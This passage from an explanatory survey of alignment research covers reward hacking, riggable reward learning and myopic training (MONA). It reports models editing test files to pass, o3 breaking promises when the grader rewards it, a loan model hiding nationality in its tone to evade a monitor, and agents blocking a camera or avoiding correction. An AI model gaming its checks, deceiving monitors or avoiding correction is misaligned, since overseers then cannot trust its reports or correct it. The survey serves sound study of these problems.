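Real judges seem open to this kind of influence. In the conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied, people gave above-average ratings when there were signs that the assistant had led them to false beliefs. An agent could exploit this, but the finding doesn't show that any model has learned to do so. No experiment described here has followed an agent that changed a real reviewer over weeks and then collected the reward.

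### Altering the record

In the last exploit, the agent changes the number that the trainer uses without changing the overseers' opinion. If the trainer doesn't notice, the agent benefits whatever the weights are.

Models have learned to interfere with the test that produces a verdict. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Højmark and colleagues report that both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The edits affect only the first verdict, which anyone who opens the files can correct.

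Changing a stored verdict after the overseers have given it would be more serious, but the evidence that agents would do this is much weaker. Williams and colleagues mention an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models could progress from flattery to tampering with their reward. The tampering was very rare, even after a sequence of training tasks designed to lead up to it. The extreme case, in which a system takes control of the record and keeps it, is so far supported only by argument.

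The exploits that researchers have seen most often are the ones that earn a reward immediately. This may reflect how people have trained models more than what models can learn, since training that stops at the first verdict can't reinforce exploits that succeed only later.

### Do models respond to what they think the grader wants?

A model can learn any of these habits without knowing that it is being graded. When Williams and colleagues let their therapist chatbot write down its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. Perhaps training simply made such replies more likely, and the justifications were a side effect.

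A model that does track its grader is a different problem, because it could switch exploits whenever its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking and measure it by changing those beliefs. Asking the model or telling it in the prompt what the grader rewards isn't reliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks will look good.

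They instead train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts:

1. For the first copy, the documents state that the automated grader rewards one style of code, while users prefer another. A typical choice is between two ways of building a list in Python.
2. For the second copy, the documents reverse the two preferences.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the first style.

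A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $f$ is the style, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. (This "gap" is a difference between two copies' behaviour, not between two verdicts.) If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the grader gap is 50 points. The conflict between the parties matters. Without it, a model might adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users wanted the same thing.

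To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could identify each. It could on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to identify the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader.

They also applied it to Redwood's two test-editing models. In the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on the list-building choice rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the first model, at least, seems to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

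The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

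The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and it could finish the job only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the job | Grader rewards honesty |
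| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents didn't make an honest model dishonest. It mostly stopped breaking its promises when it believed that the grader would reward it for keeping them. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

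This is stronger evidence than a model's written reasoning, because the researchers changed the belief and observed the effect. But it comes from a single training run of an older model, and mostly from short, simple tasks. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to find documents that worked, so if the method showed no effect in a new model, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the documents were responsible.

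The experiments changed what the model believed the grader rewards, but not what it believed about when grading happens or whether scores will be revised. Those beliefs are the most relevant ones for revised verdicts. The same method could test their effect by teaching one copy of the model that first scores always stand and another that auditors revisit them a year later. If the first copy cut more corners, it would be exploiting the gap in the sense used here. If the second spent its effort on impressing auditors, it would be trying to change the eventual verdict.

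Such a model would respond to the checks it expects, which may differ from the actual checks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2026 that agents had acted on mistaken beliefs about later checks.

### Reward within the episode or beyond it

How much effort a reward-seeking model would devote to later judges depends on which rewards it pursues. It might want a high reward only for the current episode, or it might also care about future episodes, including those of other copies of the same model.

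Shulman's point about retroactive relabelling still applies to the narrower aim, since next year's verdict can change this episode's reward. The two aims differ in how much a model gains by influencing next year's reviewer. Suppose that winning her over lowers the present reward by 0.1 and adds 0.02 to each of her next 1,000 verdicts, only one of which concerns this episode. A model with the narrower aim would lose 0.08 overall, while a model that counted all 1,000 verdicts equally would gain 19.9.

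The case for the narrower aim, caring only about the current reward, is that training tends to penalise the broader aim of caring about future episodes too when episodes affect each other. Suppose a model is rewarded in one episode for honestly reporting a rule it broke in an earlier one. If it cares about future episodes, it may hide the offence so that developers don't close the loophole, and it will score badly for the report. Training then pushes it towards the narrower aim.

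But many training runs keep episodes separate, so a broader aim may not reduce the model's reward. Models also learn from text that treats all copies of an AI as one character with one name, so the broader aim may be the more natural one to start with. A model that understood its training could also report the offence honestly to stop training from removing its broader aim.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers a third position, in which models optimise for a single action instead of the whole episode. They would normally behave just like reward-seekers and be equally useful, but might be less likely to try to take over. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the worry that models of this general kind might respond to incentives from people outside the AI project. A model that cares about late revisions might then work for an outsider who promised to reward it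 years later.

The measurements on o3 are consistent with both views. Choosing the grader's style of code earns reward now, so a model has reason to do it whether it seeks only this episode's reward or is building up trust for later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to their paper, lists as unresolved whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align. The strongest reason to think it does concerns a model that reasons, "I will please oversight now, in order to accomplish some other thing later". A test that distinguishes the two kinds of model would have to offer a lower reward in this episode in exchange for a higher one in an episode the model will never see.

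## Can the incentive to steer the later verdict be removed?

Designers can remove this incentive in several ways, all of which make the reward independent of any change the agent could cause in its later judges. But judges often revise a verdict because of something the agent did, so a reward that excludes the agent's influence also excludes many revisions worth learning from.

### A child who asks a parent for career advice

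*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that is still learning its reward function while it tries to earn reward. In the running example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent, and the answer determines which reward function she adopts. The banker's reward function will earn her 10 and the doctor's only 1, because success comes more easily in banking. For an AI system, the candidate reward functions would be the standards that its overseers might eventually apply.

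Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on what she already knows about her parents.

| What the child knows | What she gains by choosing whom to ask | Type of learning process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her parents agree, but she doesn't know on which career | Nothing, since both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | She may change the answer, but can't tell in which direction | Unriggable but influenceable |
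| Her mother will say banking and her father medicine | She chooses her own career | Riggable |

Formally, a learning process takes a complete history $h$, meaning everything the agent did and saw, and gives a probability for each candidate reward function $R$. Let $e(h)$ be the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if the expected result

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

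is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays independent of the policy from any later point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires a fixed rule $\eta$ that says which reward function is right in each possible world $\mu$, so that the agent's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

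No such rule exists for the child whose parents answer independently. In a world where her mother would say banking and her father would say medicine, the right career depends on which parent she asks, even though it ought to be a fact independent of her choice. She can't exploit this in advance, but only because she doesn't know which world she is in.

### Accepting less by every standard

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose something that is worse by every standard it might end up with. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say banking and her father medicine, and that she loses 1 point for asking her mother, whichever career she adopts. Asking her mother then earns 10 − 1 = 9 and asking her father earns 1, so she asks her mother, giving up a point to get the standard that is easier to satisfy. But asking her father would have scored 1 point higher by either standard (10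 instead of 9 by the banker's, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's).

Armstrong and colleagues prove that relabelling can make any riggable process produce this behaviour. Relabelling here means replacing the candidate reward functions with others, not rewriting the reward for a past action. The replacement must be one-to-one and preserve averages, and subtracting the same penalty from every candidate meets both conditions. So the original version of the example, in which the child loses nothing by asking, has the same defect. By contrast, the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss by every standard.

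An overseer should therefore worry about a riggable process even if the agent currently behaves well. If the agent can choose between a strict and a lenient review panel, the lenient one may also happen to be more convenient. If it became slightly less convenient than the strict one, the agent would do worse work by both panels' standards just to get the lenient panel.

### Why unriggable isn't enough

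Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads, the agent plays white and earns 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can flip a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has a 50% chance of applying with or without the switch, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that uses the switch earns 1 whenever its own side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

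The averages don't show this because they don't record which reward function goes with which situation. An agent could do the same to its overseers, without making them more lenient on average, by arranging for strict reviewers to see its easy cases and lenient reviewers to see its hard ones.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process matches some uninfluenceable one on average, if we allow enough possible worlds. For the child whose parents answer independently, the matching process can require a strange-looking reward function that neither parent recommended. In the world where both parents say banking, the right reward function can be one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

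### What the agents did in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a small grid and trained agents on it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total reward following each action. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Every move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and an agent that asks neither parent scores itself by the average of the two reward functions.

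They compared a standard agent, which adopts the first parent's answer, with a counterfactual agent, which uses the answer the mother would give if asked. They treated the mother's answer as correct when computing the true reward.

| What the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Its nominal reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
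| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but her answer counts only if the agent hears it. It takes five moves when one would be enough, which lowers its reward by 0.4.

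In the second case, the agent avoids asking a parent. It expects 4.9 from going for the money, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for one move. Asking would leave it with the doctor's reward function and at most 0.7, because reaching even the nearer parent and then the stethoscope takes three moves. But the mother would have said medicine, so the money is actually worth nothing and the agent just loses 0.1 for the move. A coding assistant that avoided an audit it expected to fail would be doing the same thing.

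In the third case, the agent asks the nearer parent. When the parents agree, this does no harm, and the agent averages 5.2. When they disagree, it follows the wrong advice and ends up with −0.3. The average of those two is 2.45.

These results follow from the definitions and don't measure how often trained systems behave this way. The counterfactual agent's advantage is also partly built in, because the experimenters made the mother's answer correct and then gave this agent that answer as its target. If they had chosen the father's answer instead, asking the nearer parent would have been right.

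### The reward in the envelope

The counterfactual agent is based on a thought experiment about an envelope. Suppose we tell a new agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what was written, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward that somebody will write in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself, so the process is highly riggable.

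The remedy is to tell the agent to maximise the reward that somebody *would have written* in an hour if we hadn't switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the forged note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

This works for any learning process. The designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$, such as staying switched off, and defines the right reward function in each world by what the original process would have learned under that default:

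$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

The envelope has to contain a rule for scoring actions, because an agent that stayed off would have taken no actions to score. For the pension advice, the agent would predict the standard the overseers would have held if it had stayed off, then apply that standard to the advice it actually gives. Winning over next year's reviewers wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change the standard they would have held without the agent.

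That is also the main drawback. Suppose the agent moves the pensions to a provider with a hidden fee, and the overseers find the fee only because the pensions are there. They decide that hidden fees should count heavily against any future advice. Without the agent, nobody would have looked, so the envelope still contains the old standard and the agent has no reason to avoid such providers. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) notes more generally that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update that wouldn't have happened under the default policy.

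A different default can reduce the loss. If the default is to give advice by a simple fixed rule, the envelope will include whatever the overseers would have learned from that advice. But they would still learn nothing from mistakes that only the trained agent makes, which may be the ones they most need to correct.

### Why revisable processes are usually riggable

Armstrong and colleagues think that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. They don't prove this, but the reason is that people modify the process in response to what they observe, which depends on what the agent does. To make a process uninfluenceable, people have to define a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

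Overseers who never treat a verdict as final want to be able to change the standard later for reasons that nobody has thought of yet. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to modify than fully unriggable ones. They leave open whether any exist.

A Bayesian version seems to remove the incentive to steer the later verdict. The agent treats what people really want as a hidden fact and their statements as evidence about it, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning. People can keep supplying evidence forever, and under certain assumptions the agent's only reason to influence them is to make their statements more informative. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its overseers really want a certain change, and their honest approval would raise this to 80%. If it had flattered them until they would approve of anything,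 their approval would carry no information, and its estimate should stay at 50%.

But the agent will still move to 80% if its model of people leaves out how flattery affects approval. It can't learn from data alone how people's statements relate to their wishes, because it never observes the wishes, so the designer has to specify that relationship. The method therefore still depends on the designer specifying it correctly at the start. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with a motive to gather information might interrogate people forcefully.

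### Which version of Bob should count?

The envelope gives authority to the people who would have existed without the agent. Carroll and colleagues compare this choice with several others in a framework they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state given the present state and action. Theirs also lets the evaluator's state of mind $\theta$ change, and with it the reward function:

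$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

An objective therefore has to specify whose standard scores each step. Bob scores a conspiracy video at −100 in his natural state and at 100 once a video has made him a believer. Suppose the system has three chances to show him one, and showing nothing scores 0. He starts in his natural state and stays there if the system shows him nothing.

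| Objective | Whose standard scores each step | Score for showing all three | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Bob's at that moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 300 | Show them |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | −300 | Show none |
| Natural shifts | Bob's at that moment if the system had done nothing | −300 | Show none |
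| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks | −300 or 300 | Depends on the pick |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every possible Bob must do at least as well as under inaction | −300 and 300 | Show none |

Training on an eventual verdict amounts to final reward. The case for it is that people's judgments generally improve with time, so the last one should be the best. But it gives the system what Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche", because it ignores every earlier objection. If natural Bob scored the videos at −1,000,000 instead of −100, showing all three would still earn 300 under final reward. Real-time reward would at least count the objection, so the system would need more than 10,000 further videos to make up for the first.

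Initial reward protects Bob here only because he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a believer, it rewards feeding him videos forever, even if he somehow loses that belief and asks the system to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging them after he would have begun to question them. Asking people again periodically may not help, since someone already locked in may repeat the old preference.

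Rewarding a system according to a person's initial wishes doesn't stop it from influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Judged by his initial wishes, the best system persuades him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new standard. The system gains nothing by pleasing the later Derek, but it still changes him to get what the earlier Derek wanted.

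The natural-shifts objective comes closest to the envelope. If Bob starts as a believer but would recover as soon as the system left him alone, the first video scores 100 and each later one scores −100, so the system shows him one video and then stops. This is better than lock-in, but the objective treats how people would have changed on their own as the best available guide. Tutors and therapists may be valuable because they change people in ways those people wouldn't have managed alone. The objective also doesn't help Derek, because he would have kept his ambition without the system.

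Under privileged reward, the designer picks the standard. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this group. The approach works well if the designer picks well, so the earlier difficulties with choosing an ideal judge apply here too.

### When the only safe action is to do nothing

The unambiguously desirable objective avoids picking a judge by consulting all of them. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ by the standard of $\theta$. A policy qualifies if

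$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that no other can improve on for some $\theta$ without making things worse for another. The rule allows influence, but only if nobody would object to it in any state of mind they could reach.

In Bob's case, showing $k$ videos scores $-100k$ by one standard and $100k$ by the other, so the only permitted number is zero. If the system could also offer a cooking video that natural Bob scores at 5 and the believer at 1, it would be permitted to show that video. How much the system may do therefore depends on how much the possible evaluators disagree.

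If every possible evaluator must accept an action, even slight disagreement among them can rule out nearly all actions. Suppose each evaluator would accept a given action with 90% probability, independently of the others. The chance that all accept it is 35% with ten evaluators and about 0.5% with fifty.

The definition also covers every state of mind that *some* policy could produce, including those that only manipulation could. Suppose a system could talk the owner of the small firm into believing that any change of pension provider is theft. That version of her can veto good advice even if nobody ever manipulates her. Excluding that version would make the rule less restrictive, but somebody would have to decide which states of mind are illegitimate, and the rule was meant to avoid that decision.

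Carroll and colleagues' other cautious objective has a similar problem. It maximises real-time reward but forbids any change to how the person's standards would otherwise have developed, and in most of their examples the only optimal policy is to do nothing. They conclude that designers have to choose between being very conservative and judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count.

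### Planning as if the standard will never change

The remedies so far try to define a standard that the agent can't influence. An alternative is to let the standard change freely and make the agent indifferent to the change. At time $k$, the agent scores its whole plan by the reward function it has at that moment, $\Theta_k$:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

When the overseers replace the function, the agent replans with the new one. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

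One example is a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that alter the function directly.

| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Changes it to reward both | Rocks and diamonds |
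| Uses the present function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user, to prevent a correction | Rocks |
| Uses the present function and ignores possible changes | Neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles | Diamonds, once corrected |

The second agent in the table shows that using the present function isn't enough to remove the incentive. If the agent's present function favours rocks and it foresees that its future self will collect diamonds, it has a reason to prevent the correction. To remove that reason, the agent has to plan as though its future self will keep following the present function, although this is false.

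Because of that false assumption, the agent wastes some work. It might spend all morning pushing rocks into the goal area and the afternoon pushing them out. It also has no reason to seek correction, so in the example it improves only because its path happens to take it past the user. It isn't clear which training methods would produce such an agent. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that methods like Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes, and that some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for them.

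Their proof assumes, among other things, that the present reward function scores states of the world and does not refer to later reward functions. If today's rule scores advice by whatever standard the overseers hold next year, the agent again has a reason to influence that standard, even if it never expects today's rule to change. So the remedy works only if the agent aims at today's standard, and then nothing stops it from exploiting faults in that standard until somebody corrects them. In the earlier example with three policies, this puts all the weight on $e_0$, and the flattering policy wins.

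Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would use an uninfluenceable learning process and ignore the possibility that people might replace that process. If the process stopped responding to corrections that people cared about, they could replace it, and the agent would have no reason to resist. This seems the most promising reply to the claim that modifiable processes are riggable, because the overseers modify the process from outside and the agent doesn't plan for their changes. However, the proposal is supported by an argument from causal diagrams, and Everitt and colleagues left practical algorithms and tests for later work.

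### Approving each step before its consequences arrive

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related idea on language models. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. Their method credits it only with

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's own forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would. They prove that when the agent chooses an action, it has no incentive to control any later state or reward.

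In one experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn the full 0.1 for correctness, and the program later passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones (both rates are invented). Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the correctness score, so thorough tests get 0.7 and trivial ones get 1.1, which favours trivial tests. MONA gives both 0.1, so the model gains nothing by making its own later evaluation easier.

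The results supported this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but it wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds.

In a second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

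The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. Given the same finances, it described a Welsh applicant favourably and an English one with suspicion. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities did not change its score.

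The third experiment used a simple agent on a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole. The episode was supposed to end after the first box, but it ended only if the camera saw the box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the experimenters made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer planning horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, the experimenters could find a horizon that avoided the cheating.

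These experiments demonstrate the mechanism strongly, but in settings built to display it. The language-model tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that is now several generations old. In the programming task, the experimenters told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it would otherwise have had little left to learn. They think this subtly affected its learning.

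### What happens when approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of approval in the loan task. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, let the copy decide, and used the result as the approval instead of rating the summary itself. The training was still myopic, but the model went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy used the hint and made more "correct" decisions.

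They present this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the hindsight simulation that Liang and colleagues used on shopping chatbots. Waiting for the outcome made the shopping chatbots more honest and the loan model less so, because the outcome measure was accurate in the shopping task but biased by design in the loan task. Pursuing the biased measure more effectively did more harm. Judging an action by its outcome therefore makes sense only if the overseers have more reason to trust the outcome measure than their own forecast.

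Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. A better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes that prediction.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the approval is the result.
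5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world.

The last is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name. Retroactive relabelling and delayed outcomes belong in that category too if the revised verdict depends on what the agent's action led to. Markets on a later verdict aren't fully safe either. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden hint and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone that the hint shouldn't be there.

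MONA removes the incentive to steer later verdicts by not training on them. The pension advice would keep its first-day rating of 0.8 even after the accountant had lowered it to 0.5. The overseers could still learn from the case and rate similar advice at 0.5 from then on. The agent would get no credit for influencing their standards, because each action's reward was fixed before the standards changed. This preserves some of the value of revision, but the model remains trained on the original, mistaken rating.

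MONA also doesn't protect the first rating. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action, so it can still gain from flattery. In the programming task, a model could also write code that looks up the expected answers in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately and combining MONA with other methods of improving oversight.

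MONA can also reduce performance. If the approval comes from an expert's accurate estimates of future reward, MONA provably does at least as well as that expert, and with perfect estimates it finds the best possible policy. But it would have struggled to discover AlphaGo's move 37, which top Go players at first took for a blunder and recognised as brilliant only after the game. Overseers who don't understand a good plan give it no more approval than a bad one. Because of this loss of performance, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

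*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a similar view. It accepts that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback, but argues that myopic training leaves much less room to do so. It also says that methods for limiting how hard a system optimises have generally not been tested on frontier systems, with myopic training the notable exception.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the experiment with the boxes and confirms the published contrast between MONA and ordinary training. It also introduces several ways of learning the approval signal from data, as a first step towards testing the different sources of approval. Using a learned signal would take less work than asking an overseer about every step. But if the data consists of forecasts that people made before they saw any results, the signal will miss what they failed to foresee.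 If the data includes the results of the agent's own actions, the incentive to steer those results may return.

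## How can a system learn if no level of feedback is ever treated as final?

A system can learn without final feedback if it treats corrections to how it learns as evidence, just as it treats corrections to its answers. But a system that is allowed to reinterpret every correction might also explain corrections away, and nobody has yet shown how to rule that out.

Methods that remove the incentive to steer overseers do so by holding something fixed. The envelope contains one rule for scoring actions, and MONA keeps the approval it trained on. In *Learning Normativity*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski asks how a system could learn if nothing were held fixed. By normativity he means correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". His main example is language. Children learn correct English even though the people around them make mistakes and no known set of rules covers every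 case. Fluent speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is right, but they are sometimes wrong. Other people's speech, the known rules and fluent speakers' judgments are therefore all evidence about correct usage, but none of them defines it.

### What overseers should be able to correct

Demski lists several things that such a system should be able to learn from. The corrections in this table are invented, and all concern a system that gives pension advice. (A loss function is the formula that training tries to minimise.)

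| Requirement | A correction the system should be able to use |
| --- | --- |
| No perfect feedback | The overseer approved the wrong file by accident |
| Uncertain feedback | She suspects that a provider hides a fee, but she isn't sure |
| Reinterpretable feedback | When she called advice "weird", she meant bad, not unusual |
| No perfect loss function | She wants low fees, but a formula that rewards low fees also favours unsafe funds |
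| Learning at all levels | When working out what clients want, the system should discount what they say during a market crash |
| Process-level feedback | The advice is fine, but the system reached it by guessing which provider she already liked |

Uncertain feedback is the easiest of these to handle. Suppose the system gives a 20% chance that the provider hides a fee. In a Jeffrey update, the overseer states the probability that the system should adopt, say 90%, so she has to get that number right. With virtual evidence, she states only how strong her evidence is. If she is nine times as likely to suspect a hidden fee when there is one as when there isn't, the odds move from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a probability of 69%. Later evidence can overturn either update.

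Retroactive relabelling changes only the rewards that somebody has reviewed, whereas reinterpretation changes what a whole class of feedback means. One of Demski's examples is a system that learns that his feedback is worse right before lunch. Say an overseer normally approves 90% of good advice and 30% of bad advice. If half of all advice is good, her approval raises the chance that a piece of advice is good to 75%. If she approves 90% of all advice, good or bad, just before lunch, her approval then leaves the chance at 50%. A system that discovers this should revise what it learned from every such approval.

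Specifying a loss function leads to a regress. Designers who can't write down what they value can have the system learn it, but then they need a formula for learning values correctly. They can have the system learn that formula too, and so on. Demski thinks each step gains something but leaves a new formula to specify. People can give explicit feedback at only a few of these levels, so the system has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly all of them.

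### Why a separate checker isn't enough

Feedback on reasoning is hard to use because deleting one bad hypothesis doesn't teach a standard Bayesian system to lower the probability of similar ones. Suppose a system assigns 30% probability to each of two hypotheses that recommend flattering the overseer, and 40% to one that doesn't. The overseer finds and deletes one of the flattering hypotheses. The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1, so the other flattering hypothesis rises from 30% to 43%.

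In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski wants hypotheses to judge one another and themselves. He rejects adding a second layer that learns which kinds of hypothesis people delete, because nobody could then correct that layer, which is as likely to contain bad hypotheses as the first. In the comments, he explains that his own approach is awkward because confidence in a hypothesis could depend on confidence in that same hypothesis. Each observation would also shift confidence in hypotheses twice, once directly and once through changes in the hypotheses that judge them. He suspects that this has to violate Bayes' rule, but he doesn't claim it would take years to sort out.

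### Recursive quantilizers, step by step

Demski's first attempted design uses quantilizers, which optimise only mildly. A quantilizer needs a scoring rule $V$, a fraction $q$ and a "safe" distribution $S$, a source of actions that are rarely catastrophic, such as advice from human professionals. It ranks the actions from $S$ by $V$ and picks one at random from the top $q$.

If a type of action has probability $\varepsilon$ under $S$, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most $\varepsilon/q$, however wrong $V$ is. For example, if one in 10,000 pieces of professional advice drawn from $S$ would ruin the client and $q$ is 5%, the quantilizer's chance of giving ruinous advice is at most 1 in 500. A system that always picked the top-scoring advice would ruin the client every time if $V$ ranked ruinous advice highest.

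Somebody still has to supply $V$, $S$ and $q$, and any of them could be wrong. Demski's design learns all three by quantilizing as well:

1. Bundle an action, a scoring rule, a safe distribution and a fraction into one package. The scoring rule and the safe distribution apply to whole packages.
2. Draw three packages from a starting distribution. Take the scoring rule from one, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from the last.
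3. Quantilize with those parts. The result is a new package.
4. Repeat with fresh draws to get a new population of packages, then run the same procedure on that population.
5. Stop when another round no longer changes the distribution of packages. Draw one package and carry out its action.

The final round selects the action. The round before it selects the rule for scoring actions, and the round before that selects the rule for scoring those rules. The regress stops once the distribution is stationary, because another level of learning would then make no difference.

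Every round handles the same kind of package, so a lesson about packages applies at every level. To learn from a correction, the system estimates which starting distributions tend to produce the package that the overseer criticised. Suppose two starting distributions are equally likely. The first leads to final packages that recommend providers with hidden fees 40% of the time, and the second 10% of the time. One simple way to update is to multiply each distribution's probability by the share of its packages that avoid the fault. The two probabilities are then in the ratio 0.6 to 0.9, so the first falls from 50% to 40%. An overseer could criticise a package's scoring rule, or its method of judging other packages' rules, in the same way.

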